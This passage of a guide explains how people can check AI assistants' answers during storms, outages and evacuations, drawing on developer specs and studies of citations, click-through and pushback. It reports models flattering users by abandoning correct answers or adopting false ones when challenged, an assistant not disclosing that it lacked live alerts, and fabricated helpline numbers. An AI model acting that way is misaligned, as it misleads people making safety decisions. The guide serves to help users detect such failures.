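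The team taught the assistant to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none. The team chose accuracy over speed, and an answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. The team hopes eventually to pass users to department staff who can help with individual cases.

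These results are encouraging for questions about tax, benefits and visas, but they may not carry over to a fast-moving emergency. GOV.UK Chat could reach 90% accuracy on stable guidance and still do badly on evacuation orders that change every hour. If 10% of answers are wrong, a $5 check is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer would make the user lose more than $50. The service encourages users to check its answers and gives them links to do so.

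### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how its models should behave, says the assistant should be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities ...". It counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as "lying by omission". An assistant that knowingly presented yesterday's estimate as today's would break this rule. Developers and users can override this rule only with explicit instructions.

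*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists a guideline called "Express uncertainty" and a separate rule called "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. False premises are particularly dangerous in emergencies, when someone may ask, "Now that the order's been lifted, which road is open?" while the order is still in effect.

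Under *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the operator (the business that deploys Claude) has instructed. For example, if a shop uses Claude only to handle orders, Claude should still do this for a customer who writes that their house smells of gas. Claude should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

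In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be calibrated and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, even if the evidence puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. When passing on a utility's estimate of when service will return, that could mean mentioning that the utility has already missed two others. But officials decide whether an evacuation order is in effect, so an assistant can be uncertain about the danger and still state clearly that the order stands.

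Askell and Carlsmith also say that an unhelpful reply is not automatically safe, and they warn against unnecessary caveats. Both companies' documents thus allow an assistant to answer while expressing a specific doubt, and neither favours routinely referring users elsewhere.

Published rules describe what developers want, which may differ from what models do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always meet the constitution's ideals. In Fadurudeen's weather test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually didn't disclose that it couldn't see live alerts, even when told to.

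### A model answer

The resident of Mill Lane asked at 6 p.m. on Tuesday when the power would return and what number to call. A good reply, with an invented phone number, would be:

> The utility's latest estimate for restoring power to Mill Lane in Harrow Bend is noon on Thursday. It published this at 3:20 p.m. today, replacing its earlier estimate of 10 p.m. tonight, and the time could change again. If the pipe that brings the supply wire in at your roof has torn off, it isn't safe to go near the wire. In that case, your power won't come back until an electrician has repaired the damage, so you should arrange that now. The utility's contact page lists its outage line as 555-0142. Here are links to that page and to the notice, which you should check again tomorrow evening before you make plans for Thursday.

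The reply names the place, so a resident of another Mill Lane would notice the mistake. It gives the issue time, so someone who rereads it on Wednesday can tell how old it is. The doubt concerns the utility's forecast, the part most likely to change. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would apply equally to every sentence, so it wouldn't help the resident decide what to check.

The reply should change if the assistant has less information or the resident is in danger:

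| Situation | Suitable reply |
|---|---|
| The assistant finds only the morning notice | "The newest notice I can find for Mill Lane is from 8 a.m. and estimates 10 p.m. tonight. It's ten hours old, so check the utility's outage page, linked here, before you rely on it." |
| It finds no notice | "I can't find a current estimate for Mill Lane. The utility's outage page, linked here, should have one. Its phone number is on your bill." |
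| The resident hasn't named a street or town | "Which street and town are you in? The estimate depends on your location." |
| The resident mentions a sparking wire | "Keep everyone away from the wire and call emergency services now." |

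## How users can check an answer before acting

Many real replies lack the place, issue time or link that the model reply for Mill Lane includes, and the user then has to find it. Five steps do most of the checking:

1. Look in the answer for the issuing body, the place and the issue time. This exposes answers about the wrong place and outdated answers that show their age.
2. Open the issuing body's own page, using an address from a bill, an official letter or a bookmark, and compare its newest notice with the answer. This catches outdated answers, plainly wrong ones and invented dates or requirements.
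3. Take phone numbers from a recent bill, the back of a bank card or the official site. This catches made-up and planted numbers.
4. Read the whole notice for words such as "unless", "except" and "only if". This catches omissions.
5. Look at the official page again just before acting. This catches changes since the first check.

The first step takes seconds and shows the user which page to open. If the danger is close, the user should leave before checking the answer.

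These steps can't correct mistakes made by the body that issued the notice. During the San Francisco blackout, PG&E's log was hours behind its press conference. If the newest notice looks old for a fast-moving emergency, the outage map, local radio and the utility's phone line are also worth trying.

The second step is much easier for someone who saved the web address before the storm. Mercado (2026), in *How to fact-check during and after a disaster*, advises people to know ahead of time whom they can trust, and lists their city, county or state emergency management department first. Searching for the department's page during a disaster is riskier because the results may include imitation sites.

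### What a citation shows

A citation is a link that an assistant gives as the source of a claim. The user can open the link to check the claim, but the page may not contain it, may be out of date, or may belong to someone other than the issuing body.

The AI company Oumi measured how often Google's AI Overviews had this problem, at the request of The New York Times. It typed questions from SimpleQA, a public set of factual questions, into Google and saved each summary with the passages it cited (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). One AI model judged whether the summary answered the question correctly, and another judged whether the cited passages supported each claim.

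Of 1,609 summaries written by Google's Gemini 3 model, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the passages they cited. Another 52% were correct but included at least one claim that the cited passages didn't support. Overall, the passages supported 67% of the 4,876 claims.

Oumi also compared Gemini 3 with its predecessor on 158 searches. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of summaries that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%. The latter two figures are shares of all 158 summaries. As shares of the correct ones, they would be about 42% and 60%. States United mistakenly described them as error rates, and the Times article, which ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, incorrectly presented them as shares of the correct answers.

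An unsupported claim may still be true. Gemini may have used text that it didn't cite and that Oumi couldn't see. Google also objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. These are fair criticisms of the study, but users can't check a claim against a source that the summary doesn't show.

Two examples in the Times article show what a user can find by looking past the summary. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three pages it cited, one had no opening date, one was inexact and one gave both years. In the other case, a man who had seen a headline about Hulk Hogan's death asked Google when the wrestler had died. The summary said there were no credible reports of his death, but the contradiction was visible without a click because a news story headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death"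 appeared directly below.

The number of citations is a poor guide to accuracy. In ISD's test of voter questions, the two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, which gave the fewest citations (867, or about three per answer), and Gemini, which gave the most (2,648, or about nine). Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and either the number or the type of sources.

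Suzgun and colleagues also found no clear link between how often chatbots cited sources and how accurately they answered news questions. Of the six chatbots tested, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them second most often but ranked fifth. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

A missing citation is a more useful warning, because it probably means the model didn't search. Uncited answers are therefore unreliable for facts that change by the hour. In ISD's test, about a third of uncited answers were complete, compared with roughly 63% of all answers in the two languages.

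The kind of site an answer links to also matters, even if it doesn't predict which model is most accurate. States United counted 3,481 links in its main round of testing. State and local government sites accounted for 41.5%, Wikipedia for 12.3%, and platforms with mixed content, such as YouTube and Reddit, for 7.6%. A YouTube link may lead to a secretary of state's official channel or to someone spreading false claims, and the user can't tell which from the answer. Unless the answer links to the issuing body's page, the user still has to search for it.

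### How often people open the links

Few people open the sources that Google's summaries cite. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). Participants clicked a cited source on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary, and were more likely to stop browsing when there was a summary.

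The true figure may be somewhat higher than 1%, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links. They also collected the summaries in April, so some people may have seen different ones in March. Even with these problems, the true figure is probably small.

People report much more checking in surveys. According to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, which is nearly half of the 9% who used chatbots for news. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news. Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (2026) reports a British study by the polling company Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to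 links.

People probably check answers less often than they report. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) describes a laboratory study that asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even so, the students clicked at most about 12% of the references, and their satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5.

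None of these studies covered emergencies. Someone deciding whether to drive home past a fire may well check more carefully than someone looking up a film star's age, but may also have less time and a worse internet connection.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

Asking the assistant whether it is sure takes less effort than opening a page, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites an older experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked if they were sure, and accuracy fell.

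*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that the effect of challenging a model's answer depends on how much the model can write before it settles on a final answer. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When one model, Qwen3-4B, could write only 96 tokens (a few sentences), its accuracy hardly changed. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 66% to about 72%.

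Lee gives a simple rule for when the question helps:

accuracy before the question < c ÷ (c + k)

Here c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. For Qwen3-4B the limit is 0.43 ÷ (0.43 + 0.14), or about 76%, so the model, which started at 66%, became more accurate. An assistant with the same rates that started at 90% would become less accurate, because in 100 answers it would correct about 4 of its 10 errors and abandon about 12 of its 90 right answers.

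A more accurate assistant may be less likely to change its right answers to wrong ones. On an easier set of science questions, Qwen3-4B started at 86% accuracy, changed only 4% of its right answers to wrong ones and gained about four points overall.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, got much worse results with open-ended trivia questions that called for short answers. The model Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 questions correctly. Tran then tried different follow-up messages on the same 200 answers:

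| What the user did | Errors corrected, out of 81 | Right answers lost, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | 0 | 5 |
| Agreed with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Said it was wrong, without giving another | 12 | 71 |
| Stated the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Stated a false answer | 1 | 77 |

By Lee's rule, simply telling this model "that's wrong" would have helped only if its accuracy had been below about 20%. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in two models, which gave up 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

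Tran's result probably differs from Lee's partly because Tran asked for brief answers. Multiple-choice questions also make correction easier, because the right answer is on the list.

In the last two rows of the table, the model tended to adopt the answer the user suggested, whether or not it was true. A resident who asks "It's 10 p.m. tonight, isn't it?" may get agreement and mistake it for confirmation. Asking "What is the latest estimate?" is safer because it doesn't suggest an answer.

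Newer commercial models may be much less likely to drop a claim when challenged. Alnasser and colleagues challenged 14 models and found that GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in only 0.8% of replies, compared with 40% for an older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These figures combine right and wrong first answers, so a model that keeps its claim may be repeating an error. An apology doesn't reliably mean that the model has dropped its claim, because 59% of the replies that contained an apology kept it.

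If the assistant changes its answer, the user has reason to check further, but not to trust the new answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave way more often when their first answer was wrong, but still abandoned some correct answers. An assistant that keeps its answer may also have missed an error. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they corrected when the mistakes came from another source.

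These experiments mostly concern facts that a model could know from training. An assistant cannot discover by rethinking its answer that a utility published a new notice at 3:20 p.m. A better follow-up is "Search for the utility's newest notice for Mill Lane and give me its issue time." This gives the user an issue time to check, although nobody seems to have tested how often this wording corrects an outdated answer.

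### Asking twice or asking another assistant

Users can sometimes expose an error by asking the same question twice. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete. According to the Times article, Google's summaries can be right in one search and wrong in an identical search seconds later.

Getting the same answer repeatedly from an AI assistant is weak evidence that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered the same difficult questions 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in about three-quarters of cases. In 48% of these high-agreement cases, the answer was wrong.

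A new chat doesn't remove the error either. Tran took the 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after a second request and asked each in a new chat. The model got none right. A new chat also won't help if the search keeps returning the same outdated page.

Assistants from different companies share many of their mistakes, so a second one is a less independent check than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agreed when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

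In ISD's test of six models, only Gemini gave Arizona's current signature deadline, so a voter who asked all six and followed the majority would have been wrong.

When two assistants disagree, the one with the better record can still be wrong. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 on questions that at least one of them answered correctly. Gemini was more likely to be right when they disagreed, but GPT-5.4 was right in a meaningful share of those cases. Comparing two assistants can therefore reveal an error, but the user needs the official page to find the correct answer.

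### Pasting in the official text

Giving the assistant the official text works much better than questioning its confidence, if the text contains the answer. Tran tested this on four models, using only errors that remained after a second request. Each model received one sentence from a document related to the question. The models corrected 67% to 76% of their errors when the sentence contained the answer, and 2% to 12% when it didn't.

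The models also abandoned up to 70% of their correct answers when given sentences that did not contain the answer. A resident who pastes in the utility's general page about storm repairs may therefore get a worse answer than before. It is safer to copy the whole notice, including its heading, place and issue time.

Anyone who has found the right notice can usually just read it. Pasting it into an assistant is most useful when the notice is long, covers many districts or is in a language the user doesn't read well. The user should still check the original for exceptions, because even a strong model can leave out key points, as GPT-5.2 did in the DisastQA test.

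### Correcting a wrong answer

Once a check has exposed an error, the best way to get a useful answer is to restate the question with the missing facts. A resident of Harrow Bend could write:

> It is 8 p.m. on Wednesday 21 October 2026, and I live on Mill Lane in Harrow Bend. Below is the utility's newest notice, published at 5 p.m. today. Using only this notice, tell me when the utility expects power to return to my street and which houses will wait longer. If the notice doesn't include this information, tell me.

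The date stops the assistant from treating an old deadline as a future one. The street and town narrow the answer to the right area, and a house number is rarely necessary. The final sentence gives the assistant an alternative to guessing. The message also doesn't suggest an answer that the assistant could repeat.

A wrong phone number is worth reporting to the company that runs the assistant, usually through the feedback button beside the answer. The report should include the exact question, the time and a screenshot, because the assistant may give the next person who asks a different number.

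Users can also report a wrong number to the organisation it was supposed to reach, which can warn its customers and look for an old page on its site that may have caused the error. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that election officials report AI errors to developers and review their own sites for stale pages and outdated PDFs. A fix may take a long time, so the person reporting the number should also warn anyone they have already given it to.

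If the user has already acted on a wrong answer, the next step depends on what they did:

| What happened | What to do now |
|---|---|
| Gave card or bank details to a false helpline | Hang up, call the bank on the number on the card, and ask it to block the card and dispute any charges |
| Left a message about a hazard on a stranger's phone | Report the hazard again, using the emergency number or the official line |
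| Returned to an area that is still under an evacuation order | Leave by the official route, and call emergency services if the way out is blocked |
| Missed a deadline | Ask the office that day about an extension, a late application or an appeal |
| Paid for something the official rules don't require | Ask the issuing body what it does require, and keep the receipt |

Saving a copy of the wrong answer can help a user explain what happened, but agencies are unlikely to waive a deadline just because a chatbot misstated it. A deadline that has passed may still be extended, as FEMA has done for storm aid.

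Electric companies in Ohio don't have to pay for food that spoils in an outage, according to *Power Outage Tips and Customer Rights* from the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state body that represents household utility customers. People who receive federal food benefits may be able to get replacements after a long outage. A household that relied on an early restoration time should throw out any perishable food it has doubts about.

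### A storm check in Harrow Bend

The following example is invented. At 8 p.m. on Wednesday 21 October, the day after the storm, a Mill Lane resident is still without power. The service mast on the house has torn off. The resident asks an assistant when the power will return, how long there is to apply for help with repairs, and what number to call. It replies:

> Power will return to Mill Lane at noon on Thursday. You can apply for a county storm repair grant until 28 November. The utility's outage line is 555-0199.

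The reply gives no issue times or links, but it names the street, the county's grant and the utility, so the resident knows which two official pages to open. Their web addresses are on the electricity bill and in a leaflet from the county.

| Claim or gap | What the resident finds | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power at noon on Thursday | A 5 p.m. notice on the utility's page moves the estimate to 6 p.m. on Friday | Outdated answer |
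| Nothing about damaged masts | The same notice warns that houses with torn-off masts need an electrician first | Omission |
| Grant open until 28 November | The county's page gives 13 November; the later date is from last year's grant | Outdated answer |
| No conditions for the grant | Applicants must photograph the damage before repairs begin | Omission |
| Outage line 555-0199 | The bill gives 555-0142 | Fabricated or planted detail |

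The two omissions matter most when they occur together. A resident who learned only about the mast would call an electrician at once and might lose the grant by having the damage repaired before photographing it. The right order is to photograph the damage from a safe distance, call the electrician and then apply for the grant.

The resident can't tell from the bill whether the assistant made up the phone number or copied it from a fraudster's page. They don't need to know before calling the real line, and dialling the false number to see who answers would be unwise.

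Different facts need rechecking at different times. The restoration time could change again, so the resident should check the utility's page on Friday afternoon before leaving a relative's house. The resident would not need to recheck the grant deadline after applying on Wednesday night.

### When the network is down

Suppose that on Thursday morning the mobile network in Harrow Bend fails too. The resident can no longer open the utility's page or reach an online assistant. An AI model that runs on the phone may still reply, but without a connection it can't retrieve the latest estimate.

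Other channels may still work, and they suit different questions:

- **The restoration time:** Utilities may accept outage reports by text message as well as by phone, app or website, and some send restoration estimates by text, according to the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel. A text may get through when a web page won't load. The customer has to learn the number, and often sign up, before the storm.
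- **An evacuation order:** In many countries, authorities can broadcast an alert to every compatible phone in an area. The phone doesn't need an internet connection or an app, but it does need a working tower nearby. These alerts are short, so local radio is a better source for routes and shelters.
- **The phone number:** The paper bill still has it, and a landline or a neighbour on another network may be able to make the call.
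- **The aid deadline:** This can wait, because the grant stays open for another three weeks.

The Ohio office recommends a storm kit with a battery-operated radio or television and backup power for a mobile phone. Users could also keep a written list of official phone numbers and web addresses in the kit. The office also suggests leaving one lamp switched on, which shows when power is back more reliably than an estimate does.

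People who depend on electrical medical equipment need a backup no matter what restoration time they are given. They can ask their electric company to put them on its list of critical customers, but the Ohio office warns that being on the list doesn't guarantee immediate power.

A saved answer becomes less reliable the longer the phone is offline. If the last official message was an order to leave, a resident should treat it as still in force until local officials announce that it has ended. A lack of new messages may mean only that the phone has lost its signal.
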